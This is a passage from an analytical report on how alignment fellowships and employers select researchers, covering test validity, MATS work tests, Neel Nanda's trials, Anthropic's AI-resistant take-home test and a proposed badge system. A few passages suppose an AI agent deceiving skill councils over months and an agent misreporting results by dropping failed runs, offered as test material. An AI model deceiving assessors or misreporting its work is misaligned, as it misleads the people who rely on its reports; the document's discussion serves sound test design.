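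|---|---|---|
| Faculty ratings | 0.50 | 4,939 |
| First-year grades | 0.41 | 45,617 |
| Citations to publications | 0.23 | 2,306 |
| Completing the degree | 0.22 | 6,304 |
| Research productivity | 0.11 | 3,328 |

The weakest result is for research productivity, the outcome closest to what an alignment programme wants. The correlation is 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. The result for faculty ratings is more encouraging, because these resemble the mentor ratings that the coding test failed to predict. However, faculty may base their ratings partly on coursework, and a summer fellowship involves little of that.

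### How tests compare with other ways of hiring

Reviews of this kind usually adjust their correlations upwards to allow for range restriction, and those adjustments can be too large. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found such overcorrection throughout research on hiring.

Sackett and colleagues show that when an employer hires the better half of applicants purely on a test, the standard deviation of scores falls from 1 to 0.60 among those hired. To correct for this, a researcher should multiply the observed correlation by about 1.67. But in roughly 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees, whom the employer had hired by some other method. Scores in such a group usually vary almost as much as among applicants, and the right correction is under 10%. Earlier reviewers had applied the large corrections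 from the first kind of study to both kinds.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, a follow-up by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), compares the new estimates with those in a very influential review from 1998. These are some of the predictive validities for overall job performance:

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
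| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A newer estimate for general mental ability is lower still, at 0.23. These tests also had the largest gap between Black and White test takers of any method compared, at 0.79 standard deviations. The gap for structured interviews was 0.23 standard deviations.

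The difference in validity between structured and unstructured interviews is probably the most useful figure for an alignment programme. A structured interview asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale, and its estimated validity is more than twice that of an unstructured one. A programme can therefore get much of the benefit of standardisation without writing an exam. However, results vary widely between employers, and the validity of structured interviews is probably below 0.18 in about one setting in ten.

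Methods that draw on the job itself generally did better than tests of broad abilities or personality. But Sackett and colleagues caution that work samples and knowledge tests don't suit entry-level posts where people learn the job after they start, as many newcomers to alignment do. A knowledge test may favour someone who would be productive this month over someone who would overtake them within a year.

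Range restriction could still have been important at MATS despite the revised figures, because reviewers probably used the coding test to choose fellows. The usual correction would be too small there, because it adjusts only for the narrower spread of scores and not for applicants making up for low scores with other strengths. In the first worked example, it would raise the correlation from 0.09 to about 0.11, when the true figure is 0.35.

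### A short test of forecasting

Alignment programmes could look to forecasting for an example of a short test that its designers checked against real performance. Forecasting tournaments take months to identify "superforecasters", people whose predictions are reliably accurate across many subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has developed a test that takes one hour.

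Some of the test's questions measure reasoning skills, such as whether people consider how common something is before they consider the details of a case. Others ask for real forecasts of a quantity. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues explain that each person gives five increasing numbers, which describe how likely they think different outcomes are. Someone forecasting a share price might give the values they think it has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. This rewards people for knowing how uncertain they should be, as well as for a good central guess.

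*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the test explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy on a wide variety of events. An article of the same name on the blog Telling the Future gives a lower figure, more than 60%. These correspond to correlations of about 0.87 and 0.77, roughly double the highest correlation in the hiring research. The top fifth of test takers forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters.

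Forecasting skill is unusually easy to test because accuracy has an objective score, researchers can average it over many questions, and part of the test is itself forecasting. Alignment research has none of these advantages. Even in forecasting, only two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test, so a programme that considered only the top quarter would have missed a third of them.

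The more transferable lesson is how the designers chose their questions. They compared the test with a direct measure of performance and looked for abilities that helped predict performance beyond what general intelligence predicted. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating beliefs on new evidence both did. An alignment programme could likewise try many kinds of question and keep those that predict good research, instead of starting with an existing commercial test.

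### What an alignment test could measure

Knowledge would be the easiest to test. Candidates could explain how a training method works, or say what conclusion an experiment supports. Job-knowledge tests work well in hiring, and an outsider can learn the material from free sources. But scores would depend heavily on how much time candidates had already spent reading, and the questions would need factual answers. If a test asked which risks are most serious, a thoughtful dissenter could lose marks, as in MATS's ranking exercise.

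Coding is also easy to test, but commercial tests measure a narrow part of it. They pose a well-defined problem with a correct answer and a time limit. Researchers experimenting on language models often have to decide what to build and work out whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. A coding test may work best as a minimum requirement, to confirm that someone can program at all, with no extra credit for a high score.

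Testing whether candidates can find flaws in arguments seems more promising. Test designers could write short research reports containing known mistakes, such as a missing control group, a striking result found by trying 50 comparisons, or a conclusion broader than the experiment supports. Candidates would gain marks for each mistake they found and lose marks for false alarms. People who disagree about which alignment research is worthwhile can usually agree that an experiment lacks a control. The reports could explain any specialised terms, so candidates wouldn't need years of background reading. The drawback is that some excellent critics never have good ideas of their own.

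Choosing good problems is closer to what senior researchers mean by research taste, and much harder to score. MATS introduced a test of it for cohort 10.0, and about half of the empirical applicants in Stage 3 took it. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test predicted mentors' rankings of applicants about as well as the composite score did. The test and composite scores had a correlation of only 0.03, so the test could add information that the rest of the application lacks. However, the applicants who took it were already stronger than those who didn't, and the improvement from combining it with the composite could be due to chance. Mentor ratings were also not yet available for comparison.

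A test of research taste needs an answer key that isn't just a senior researcher's opinion. One option would be to describe pairs of finished but unpublished experiments and ask which gave the clearer result, so that the answers would be facts, as in forecasting. This would measure how well applicants can predict what an experiment will show, but not how well they can judge whether it is worth doing. Longer tasks that imitate research could test more of that judgement, but would cost much more per applicant.

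### Coaching and help from AI

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative once people work to score well on it. A test that decides who gets a fellowship will attract practice books, paid tutors and leaked questions. Miller and colleagues note that people who can afford coaching can learn strategies for the GRE, and that some students never hear how important the exam is. In alignment, the equivalent advantage would be having a friend who took the test last year.

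A candidate who spends a month learning to spot missing control groups becomes a better researcher as well as a better test taker. Sackett and colleagues see an advantage in tests of this kind, because a programme can tell rejected candidates what to study. Preparation is harmful when it raises the score without improving the skill, as when candidates memorise question formats. Free practice material would at least make that kind of preparation available to everyone.

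Cheating with AI is a more serious problem because it requires no preparation. A language model can solve many short coding problems and find many flaws in a written argument. When places are scarce, even a few cheaters can displace a large share of the honest applicants who should have advanced. Suppose 2,000 people take an unsupervised test and the top 200 advance. If 5% of them use a model that gives them a near-perfect score, those 100 people take half the places. If 10% do it, there may be no places left for honest applicants.

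The programme could supervise the test, but test centres charge fees and may be far away, and software that watches people through their cameras requires a private room and a reliable connection. These burdens fall mainly on the outsiders the test is meant to help. A cheaper alternative is to let everyone take the test at home and ask those who pass to explain their answers in a short call. Calls of 15 minutes with 200 people would take 50 hours.

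A programme could also let all applicants use AI. This would be realistic, since researchers use these tools at work, but the test would have to be too hard for a model's first answer to be good enough. The test writers would need to check that again whenever a better model came out. Applicants who pay for the best model might also have an advantage, unless the programme gave everyone the same one. Questions about future events have no answer key that could leak, although a candidate could still submit a model's forecast.

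### How to find out whether a test works

To learn how well a test predicts performance, a programme would need to give it to every applicant before rejecting anyone, and withhold the scores from the people who choose fellows. In the worked example, if selectors had used only O, the correlation between T and performance among those admitted would have been 0.37, almost the same as among all applicants. Applicants with low scores would not have needed other strengths to compensate, because the scores would not have affected selection.

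Hiding the scores may not be enough. Good coders tend to have projects and jobs that reveal their skill, so selectors would still be choosing partly on what the test measures. The programme should also admit some people at random, perhaps from everyone who meets a low minimum standard. Their results would show how the test works across nearly the whole pool, and how well the people selectors would have rejected perform.

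The number of people needed depends on how strong a relationship the programme hopes to find. With the usual standards, which are an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, it would need:

| True correlation | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.11, as for the GRE and research productivity | about 650 |

A fellowship that gave 20 of the 120 places in each cohort to randomly chosen applicants would have 85 such fellows within five cohorts, or less than two years at three cohorts a year. Several programmes using the same test could together reach that number sooner. The three MATS cohorts had 198 fellows with both a coding score and mentor ratings, which would have been enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 if MATS had not used the scores in its decisions.

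The programme would then have to follow the fellows for several years, since the first mentor rating is a poor guide to a research career. Ideally, experienced researchers would assess the fellows' later work without knowing their test scores or how they got in. Following rejected applicants would also be useful, though comparing them with fellows would be harder to interpret because the fellowship itself helps people's careers.

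Mentors have little time, and some of the people they got through random places would be weaker than those they would have chosen. But drawing lots only among applicants near the cut-off loses little when selectors can't tell which of them are good. This would provide less information than a draw from the whole pool, since it covers a narrower range of people, but mentors might be much more willing to accept it.

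A trial in which the scores don't count would also overstate the test's predictive validity. Applicants would have no reason to cheat or hire a tutor, and some wouldn't try very hard. Once a programme used the scores to select fellows, their predictive validity could fall within a round or two. The programme would therefore need to fill a few places at random in every later cohort and compare those fellows' performance with the scores they got when the test counted.

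## Work samples and paid trials

Programmes use work samples to find out whether a stranger can do research. The candidate does a piece of the job, or something very like it, and an assessor judges the result. Test designers, by contrast, have to break research into small questions with known answers, and the most important parts of research are hard to break up this way.

With work samples, assessors don't have to decide in advance how much mathematics or coding a researcher needs. An applicant who programs slowly but thinks of a revealing experiment can still produce good work. However, research on hiring suggests that work samples may favour people who already know the job. A longer task reduces this problem because candidates have time to learn and assessors can see how much they learned.

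### Neel Nanda's selection process

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies the internal workings of models to explain their behavior. He has worked with about 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, and runs his own three-step selection process.

Applicants first choose a problem in interpretability, spend about 12 hours on it (20 at most) and send Nanda a write-up. He allows two more hours for a summary. General study beforehand doesn't count towards the limit. Applicants can submit work they have already done, but he holds it to a higher standard. He looks for clear writing, technical skill, scepticism about their own results and good choices of what to try. Ideally, he also learns something new from the application.

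About 32 people then enter a paid five-week online exploration phase. They spend three weeks part-time on reading, talks and small projects, then two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda selects about eight of them for the twelve-week programme, based largely on the sprints. During the programme, each pair writes a paper and meets him for an hour and a half a week.

Nanda asks so much of applicants mainly because he wants the most promising people, not just those who look good on paper. He tries to judge potential more than past achievements. He considers the task a fairly realistic simulation of research, though he still calls the process "super noisy".

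Some noise is unavoidable, because a good researcher can easily pick a problem that leads nowhere in 12 hours. Suppose people's scores on two such tasks had a correlation of r = 0.4. The average of k tasks would then have a correlation of √(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)) with a person's average over a very large number of tasks, which is 0.63 for one task, 0.76 for two and 0.85 for four. Each extra task improves the estimate, but by less than the one before. Nanda's process limits the extra work by giving the longer trial to only 32 people. The sprint has its own source of noise, because a strong partner can make anybody look better.

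His fellows have varied backgrounds. The 33 people in four recent cohorts included ten machine learning PhD students, recent PhD graduates or postdocs, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two financial traders. Five of the eight in cohort 8.0 had done little interpretability work before. Nearly all recent fellows have published a conference paper as joint first author.

These results are impressive, but Nanda is describing his own programme, and his supervision may deserve as much credit as his selection. Some people he didn't choose also did well. In cohort 8.0, he helped eight to ten people who didn't get past the exploration phase to write papers on their sprint projects, and five found other mentors. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, another mentor, Conmy, will also interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take.

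### The 2026 round

*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the same three steps for summer 2026. Applications closed on 23 December 2025, the exploration phase ran from 2 February to 6 March, and the main programme was due to run from 1 June to 21 August. Any papers from the programme are too recent to show much about how well the selection worked.

The MATS data on cohort 10.0 give an early result. Of Nanda's trainees in the general applicant pool, nine had passed on the language model's composite score and 14 had failed. Mentors ranked five of the nine (56%) and eight of the 14 (57%). Among people Nanda had already selected, passing or failing on the composite score made almost no difference to whether mentors ranked them.

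MATS points out that none of the other 892 rejected empirical applicants was ranked, but that comparison means little because streams didn't normally see those applications. Most of the rankings of the failed trainees came from Nanda's own process, so the figures mainly show that his assessments differed from the language model's. To find out which were right, somebody else would have to judge the trainees' research later.

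### Two shorter tests at MATS

Few mentors could run a five-week trial for 32 people. The research-taste test that many empirical streams used in cohort 10.0 is much shorter, and asks applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS gives the results for 393 people:

| Result | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
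| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The test, with an AUC of 0.63, was about as good as the composite score at predicting who would be ranked, and the two scores were almost unrelated.

This is encouraging, but being ranked is a selection decision, not a measure of performance. Streams chose to use the test and presumably saw the results, so some mentors may have ranked applicants because of their scores. The scores of ranked and unranked applicants also overlapped a good deal. In MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, half of the ranked applicants scored below 54.1, and a quarter of the unranked ones scored above 55.2.

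The same analysis suggests cutting the test from two parts to one. Scores on the two parts have a correlation of 0.64, and the first part alone predicted ranking as well as the full test did. A one-part test would save applicants time with little loss of accuracy, at least in predicting mentors' choices.

The most worrying result is that the 24 people flagged for misusing AI scored as well as the top tier. MATS is reassured that mentors ranked only three of them, but mentors could discount only the cases that somebody had caught. If MATS caught half of those who misused AI, another 24 people probably received similar scores, and many of them would be among the 55 in the top tier.

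Policy applicants took a writing test instead. According to the commentary, ranked applicants scored visibly higher on it, but in the table the 16 ranked and 66 unranked applicants have the same average score, 3.2.

The Anthropic and OpenAI stream's five-hour take-home test tested research engineering. The six people who got offers averaged 31.8 points and the 80 rejected after the test averaged 22.2, so the mentors evidently took the results seriously. Other mentors wanted different things, and 29% of the people in the rejected group were ranked by at least one stream.

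The composite score had no detectable correlation with the results, and most of its components did no better. The mark for software engineering had the highest correlation, 0.15, which could easily be chance. People with higher marks for mathematics did somewhat worse, even though that mark was among the most useful for predicting whom mentors would rank. The AUC for predicting an above-average result from it was 0.34, and even the top of the plausible range was below 0.5. MATS made many comparisons on a small and highly selected group, so the reversal may not be real. But different streams may plausibly need different people, in which case a single score would serve some streams badly.

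### Open Philanthropy's three-month trial

Open Philanthropy tried a much longer work sample when hiring research analysts in 2018 (Muehlhauser 2019, *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*). After a résumé screen, candidates did three paid work tests from home and had an interview. Twelve people then came for a three-month salaried trial. Nearly all of them worked on the same large project, an evaluation of the foundation's farm animal welfare programme. The foundation hired four of the twelve, and it hired a fifth person without a trial because their work tests were so good.

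Even with all this evidence, the foundation usually didn't have a good idea of who suited the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted it could cut this to much less than four to six weeks. The analysts would be doing work the foundation had mostly not done before, so it had no finished examples to show them and no settled idea of what a good result looked like.

This should make alignment programmes more modest about what they can learn from an afternoon's test. Nanda is better placed because he has supervised dozens of similar projects and knows what a strong one looks like after two weeks. Someone assessing an entirely new line of theoretical research may be closer to the foundation's position.

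Muehlhauser also found a trade-off between relevance and fairness. The foundation borrowed some tests from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. These seemed fair and reliable but were less relevant to the job. The foundation also wrote a new test that imitated the evaluation of a grant, which was more relevant but may have favored people who already knew certain ideas. A new alignment work sample would probably have the same fault at first, so it would be sensible to try it on existing researchers and on capable people from other fields before using it to reject anyone.

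The work tests didn't bring in many strangers. Of the 58 people who did best on them, 90% had heard about the job through several sources in the foundation's existing networks, and none came from cold outreach. Markers graded the tests without seeing names, so favouritism on their part is an unlikely explanation. But Muehlhauser doesn't say what share of all applicants came through those networks. If it was also about 90%, insiders did no better than outsiders, and the problem was that too few outsiders applied.

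Applicants from abroad did fairly well. About 40% of all applicants said they would need an American visa, as did 30% of the top 58. But the foundation had difficulty getting visas at the time, so even someone who had done excellent work on a blind-graded test could be hard to hire.

The trial was expensive. The foundation offered three months of severance pay to anyone who didn't get a job at the end. If all twelve finished and eight received severance, the foundation paid 60 months of salary for four hires, or 15 months per hire, plus staff time and housing support. The trial was also more stressful for participants than the foundation had expected, and the foundation decided not to run another on that scale soon.

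### A test that the models could pass

Most organisations can't afford trials like this, so they use a take-home test lasting a few hours. Anthropic's performance engineers, who make its models run faster, have had to replace their test repeatedly because the company's own models kept passing it. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* explains how this happened.

In the original test, candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated AI chip. Tristan Hume designed it to resemble the job without requiring knowledge of deep learning. He wanted candidates to have many chances to do well, so that the result wouldn't depend on one clever idea. He also wanted enough depth that even strong candidates wouldn't finish. More than 1,000 people have taken the test, and dozens now work at Anthropic. Several of the team's best performers came straight from undergraduate degrees,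 and the company felt able to hire them because of their test results. This is among the most encouraging evidence for people without credentials, although Hume gives no figures for how well test scores predicted performance on the job.

Candidates could use AI from the start, as they would at work. By May 2025, more than half would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all human solutions, so Hume shortened the test to two hours and started it at the point where that model began to struggle. Several months later, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score within the two hours, and the person who set that score had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

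A simple calculation shows why the test worked for so long and then failed. Suppose a test ranks people perfectly when they work alone, but everyone who would do worse than the model submits the model's answer. If the model beats a share q of candidates, the chance of correctly ordering two random candidates is 1 − q²/2, counting a tie as half correct. When q is 0.5, the chance is still 0.88. When q is 0.95, it falls to 0.55, only slightly better than guessing, but the employer can still identify the top 5%, who may be the only people it wants. When q reaches 1, everyone submits the model's answer, so the test can't distinguish between candidates.

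Hume considered banning AI but disliked the idea, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. He also rejected asking candidates to do much better than Claude alone. People typically need half of a two-hour test to understand the problem, and by then they would be trying to catch up with what the model had done.

Hume next tried a difficult problem from his own work, but Claude solved that too, probably because engineers have written a lot about similar problems. He finally chose a set of puzzles in a tiny, very unusual programming language. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried on it, and his colleagues beat the model. The puzzles are less realistic, since nobody at Anthropic programs like this, but Hume suggests that they work because they simulate novel work.

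Hume reports that scores on the new test correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work. That is reassuring, but if the two always agreed, Anthropic wouldn't need the test. The test helps outsiders who score high despite thin résumés, and Hume doesn't say how often they turn out well. He published his account in January 2026, and models have improved since then, so the puzzles may already need replacing.

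### What to measure when researchers use AI agents

Nanda handles the same problem by letting applicants use any tools they like. He strongly recommends language models because he wants to know how well someone will do research with the tools they would use in practice. Applicants are responsible for the quality of what they submit, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output.

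Allowing AI agents in work samples seems right in principle, since a test without them would measure skills that researchers use less and less. But if assessors score only the finished product, they may be scoring the agent's work rather than the candidate's. A work sample needs to focus on what the person still contributes.

Hume says his colleagues spend more of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that a system does what it should, and simplifying Claude's code. He finds these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background.

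Checking an agent's work is probably the easiest of these skills to turn into a task. A programme could adapt the flaw-finding test suggested earlier by giving every candidate the same project, with code, logs and a report in which an agent claims that a change in training made a model more honest. The flaw might be that the agent dropped the failed runs from its average, or that the model only learned to give shorter answers. Candidates would have a few hours to run one further experiment and decide whether to believe the result. They could use their own agents but would have to judge those agents' claims too. The planted errors would have to be ones that current models usually miss.

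The ability to choose a good problem is harder to assess. Applicants who pick their own problem, as Nanda's do, can't look up the answer, but they can use a model to suggest a topic. Assessors could ask for a short record of the main decisions, including ideas the candidate abandoned and why. Candidates could use a model to fabricate this record, so assessors would also need to talk to them. Someone who directed the project should be able to explain what they would have done if the main experiment had given the opposite result.

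A conversation also helps reveal research ability that may not show in the write-up, which neither Nanda's nor Hume's written instructions can fix. Two applicants may submit equally good work, but one who steered an AI agent through ten wrong turns has shown much more research ability than one who accepted its first suggestion.

### Who can spare the hours

Work samples shift much of the effort of selection onto applicants. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS tells empirical applicants to expect a coding assessment of three to five hours, in addition to the initial application and any interviews and work tests that individual mentors add. One applicant to cohort 6.0, who had an unusually large number of interviews, recorded spending 31 hours on the whole process.

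If 500 people each spent 16 hours on a task like Nanda's, they would do 8,000 hours of work, or about four years of full-time work for one person, to compete for 32 places in the exploration phase. Reading each submission for 30 minutes would take 250 hours, most of which has to come from someone who can recognise good research. Paying applicants $25 an hour would cost $200,000. If a one-hour test first reduced the 500 to 100, applicants' total hours would fall to 2,100 and the pay for the long task to $40,000, but the programme would lose any talented applicants the short test missed.

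The hours are also harder for some people to find. A parent with a full-time job may go months without the free weekend that a student can often spare. Nanda's two-week, full-time sprint could use up most of a year's holiday. He warns applicants about this and about the timing of most events in the exploration phase, which run from 5 to 8 p.m. in Britain, the middle of the night in Tokyo.

Open Philanthropy had worried that its demanding process would drive people away, but fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew. This offers limited reassurance, because most applicants never reached the trial and the count leaves out anyone who read the job advertisement and didn't apply. Of the 17 people invited to the trial, 12 took part. Muehlhauser doesn't explain the difference, though one of the other five may have been the person hired without a trial.

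Paying applicants helps most when it starts early in the selection process. MATS's Residency offers some shortlisted applicants a paid work test. This is fair to those who reach it and costs little, but it comes too late to help people who couldn't afford the unpaid stages before it.

Another way to limit the burden on applicants is to make the task worth doing even if they are rejected. Nanda has tried to do this, and some rejected applicants told him they had enjoyed the task so much that they decided on a research career. The median participant in the exploration phase considers it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, but these participants were all accepted, and rejected applicants might give a lower figure.

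### Trials lasting years

Some alignment research may need a far longer trial. In one forum discussion, a newcomer said that the potential to find a wholly new approach is hard to see, perhaps even for the person who has it. A commenter who had done research at MIRI agreed, and said the obvious way to test whether newcomers can contribute is to pay them to investigate the problem from scratch for one to four years. The commenter admitted that this would be expensive for everyone involved.

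At the MATS stipend of $5,000 a month, a paid trial of one to four years would cost $60,000 to $240,000 a person, not including computing or supervision. A funder could spend less by ending some of the grants each year. If it started with 80 people and kept half of them each year, it would fund 150 person-years of work over four years instead of 320, and spend $9 million instead of about $19 million.

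But it would then have to judge people after only a year, when someone pursuing an original idea may have little to show. Waiting the full four years wouldn't entirely solve this, because alignment researchers might still disagree about whether the result was any good.

The commenter expected most unsuitable people to realize fairly quickly that they were unsuitable, because they would notice they were making no progress. This would spare the funder some decisions. But the people who give up soonest may just be those who are most honest about their progress, or who have a family to support.

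One commenter's cheaper suggestion is to take an ordinary job, spend five hours a week on original alignment research, and do more if it goes well. The commenter had proposed this to about ten people. A few had ended up at MIRI, but the commenter didn't know whether it had worked for any of the others. People who try it may absorb their employer's opinions or run out of energy. It is also slow, since five hours a week adds up to only about six full-time weeks in a year.

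### Admitting people in order to learn

A programme that gives trials only to the applicants who look most likely to succeed never learns about the kinds of people it has always passed over. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman treat choosing whom to try as a "bandit problem", named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts can keep playing the one that has paid best so far, or try the others in case one is better.

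One study tested ways to screen résumés for professional services jobs at a Fortune 500 company, where only about one in ten people interviewed got a job. According to IndustryWeek, it compared three algorithms. The first used past data to predict which applicants were likely to be hired, using fixed rules. The second also started from past data but updated its predictions as results came in. The third updated too, and gave applicants a bonus when its estimate of their quality was uncertain. According to HR Dive, applicants could earn this bonus for an unusual degree subject, home region or work history.

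To see how the bonus works, suppose a programme has tried 200 people with a familiar background, 24 of whom did very well, and 10 with an unfamiliar background, one of whom did very well.

| | Success rate | Uncertainty (standard error) | Rate plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar background | 12% | 2.3 points | 14.3% |
| Unfamiliar background | 10% | 9.5 points | 19.5% |
| Unfamiliar, after 90 more people and 6 more successes | 7% | 2.6 points | 9.6% |
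| Unfamiliar, after 90 more people and 17 more successes | 18% | 3.8 points | 21.8% |

If the programme went by success rates alone, it would favour the familiar group and might never discover its mistake. With a bonus of one standard error, it would try more people from the unfamiliar group. If they did badly, the bonus would shrink and the programme would return to favouring the familiar group, but if they did well, it would have found a better source of talent.

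*Hiring as Exploration* reports that the exploring algorithm chose a more demographically diverse group for interview, and better candidates, as measured by how many were eventually hired. So at this company, giving a chance to applicants whose quality was uncertain didn't require accepting weaker ones. But the researchers tested the algorithm on past applicants, and had to estimate the results for those the company hadn't interviewed. Being hired is also a selection decision, like being ranked at MATS, so if the company's interviewers had the wrong idea of a good employee, the algorithm would have learned to choose people who fit that idea.

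The approach is almost the reverse of what MATS did in cohort 10.0, when it gave less weight to distant experience. That made MATS less likely to find out how well applicants with such experience do.

Exploration would be harder in alignment than in a large company. A cohort of 120 fellows might include only a few people from each unusual background, and it takes years to learn how their research turned out. Exploration is also useful only if the programme records the results and uses them in later decisions. A mentor with one place to fill has little reason to take a chance for the sake of future cohorts, so the programme would probably have to reserve places or pay for them separately.

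A programme could test applicants it is unsure about with a much smaller commitment by offering them a short paid trial before deciding on the fellowship. Nanda's exploration phase already has room for about 24 more people than he can keep. If a programme reserved a quarter of 32 such places for the applicants whose potential it found hardest to judge, eight of them would get five weeks to show what they could do, and no mentor would have to commit a whole summer to any of them.

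## Badges and public records of skill

A badge is a public record that somebody passed a defined test of skill, so one success could count with every fellowship and funder that accepts it. At present, people who spend 12 or more hours on one programme's work sample usually have nothing to show the next programme if the first rejects them. Badges would also let outsiders know what to aim for. One experienced professional trying to move into AI safety was told to show initiative by building something, but found nobody who could say what kind of project would count.

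*How I learned to stop worrying and love skill trees* (junk heap homotopy, 2023) proposed a system of alignment badges called Blackbelt. Its pseudonymous author had recently failed to get a number of fellowships, couldn't easily move to Berkeley, and had shelved the project several times. A small core existed in May 2023, and the author promised a live demo within hours and a restored server within weeks. No launch, user figures or later progress report seems to be public, so Blackbelt is best treated as a design untested on real candidates.

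### From a first test to a profile

Blackbelt defines a minimally competent expert by what they should be able to do, not which textbooks they should have read. It breaks this competence into skills and arranges them in a graph, in which each skill points to the more advanced skills that require it. The graph can't contain loops, so no skill is indirectly its own prerequisite. Each skill has one test, which anyone adding the skill must pass first.

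The programmer in Nairobi whom nobody in the field could vouch for might start with the test for multiplying two matrices and upload a photograph of her written working. The skill's council, a group of people who have already passed, reviews her attempt. If they approve it, she becomes a member of that skill and can enter a private area where members share what they know about it. Otherwise, she can try again as often as she likes.

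She goes on to train a program to recognise handwritten digits, and then to write backpropagation from scratch, which is the procedure for working out how to adjust each part of a neural network to reduce its errors. Members can repeat a test, and they earn badges for doing so a certain number of times. If she stays active she may join a council and judge other people's attempts. Her badges appear on a profile, which she can link to from a grant application. After a year, it might look like this invented one:

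| Skill | What she submitted | Times passed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two matrices | Photograph of her working | 5 |
| Train a digit classifier | Code and accuracy on new images | 3 |
| Write backpropagation from scratch | Code | 3 |
| Summarise a technical report in 100 words | Text | 10 |
| Reproduce a published alignment result | Code, logs and a four-page report | 1 |

A grantmaker would learn from the first three rows that she can probably program and knows some basic machine learning. The last row is much more useful, mainly because there is a report to read. If the profile linked to it, the grantmaker could spend 20 minutes on it and form an opinion without having to trust the council.

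### Can many tests defeat Goodhart's law?

A badge that helps people get money will attract some who want the badge without learning the skill. The author thinks this is mostly a problem when there is only one measure. Someone may find a trick for one test, but would struggle to find tricks for ten or two hundred tests that overlap as little as possible.

Blackbelt allows unlimited attempts at each test, which makes its badges weaker evidence of skill. Suppose a bluffer has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, and all attempts are independent. The chance of passing ten tests on the first try is about 1 in 10 million, but with up to ten attempts at each test, the chance of collecting all ten badges rises to 32%. Showing the number of failed attempts on the profile would expose most bluffers, but it would also embarrass beginners, who are supposed to learn by trying.

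Language models are a bigger problem because they make the tests far less independent. A person who would otherwise need a different trick to fake each of ten unrelated skills can use one model that does all ten tasks. If the model passes each test 95% of the time, its user has a 60% chance of passing all ten at the first attempt, and a 98% chance with one retry per test. An honest expert might do no better. Even if the skills are still quite different for a human, passing the tests no longer shows that the person has them.

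The author worried that somebody would use a large public collection of tests to train an AI agent. They expected this to be about as hard as building human-level AI, because the agent would have to fool people over long periods in many different situations, so they thought it would become a problem only very late.

That now looks too optimistic. A 2026 model can easily implement backpropagation or summarise a report in 100 words. GPT-4, which was already available when the post appeared, could probably have passed several of the example tests. A council sees one file at a time and the account belongs to a real person, so the agent doesn't have to keep up a deception for months either.

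Harder tests would help only for a while. One of the post's examples is proving a lemma in a specialised branch of alignment theory. *Mo Putera's Shortform* reports that the mathematician Jared Lichtman called a proof by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro "from The Book", the imaginary volume in which Paul Erdős said God keeps the most elegant proofs. This is informal praise for one proof, but Lichtman is an expert on the problem. Someone in the same thread adds that mathematicians also invent definitions and concepts, which a request for a proof doesn't test.

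Follow-up calls could catch cheating on a single test, but they are impractical for 200 tests per candidate. It would make more sense to use them for a few advanced skills and treat the simpler badges as a record of practice. The author also suggests adding checks that the candidate is human, which would stop a fully automated account but not a person who copies a model's answers.

### Who judges the judges

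Choosing judges from the people who have already passed has a large practical advantage, because the supply of judges grows with the number of candidates. Senior researchers could never do all the judging. If 2,000 people attempt 20 skills each, and three judges each spend 10 minutes on every attempt, the judging takes 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

It is less clear why the judges would be good. The creator of a skill usually starts its council, and after that membership depends on a leaderboard. The author says inactive members may lose their vote but doesn't otherwise explain how the leaderboard ranks people. The people with the most spare time may not be the best judges, and a group of friends could approve each other's work. Some judges will also compete with the candidates for the same grants. The author raises this problem and answers only that people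 should use Blackbelt if they enjoy it.

The system has two main safeguards. Approvals stay on a permanent, partly public record, which should deter judges who care about their reputation. And anybody who feels unfairly excluded can create a rival skill with the same prerequisites. The author expects lax councils to be found out eventually, when their members can't pass more advanced tests. A rival skill protects a candidate from a bad council, but a grantmaker would then have to find out which of two similarly named badges is stricter, and that is no easier than finding out whether an unknown referee is reliable.

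Like personal networks, councils could narrow the range of opinions in the field, because the people they admit become the next judges. This is unlikely to matter for a skill like matrix multiplication, but it could matter a good deal for judging a research proposal.

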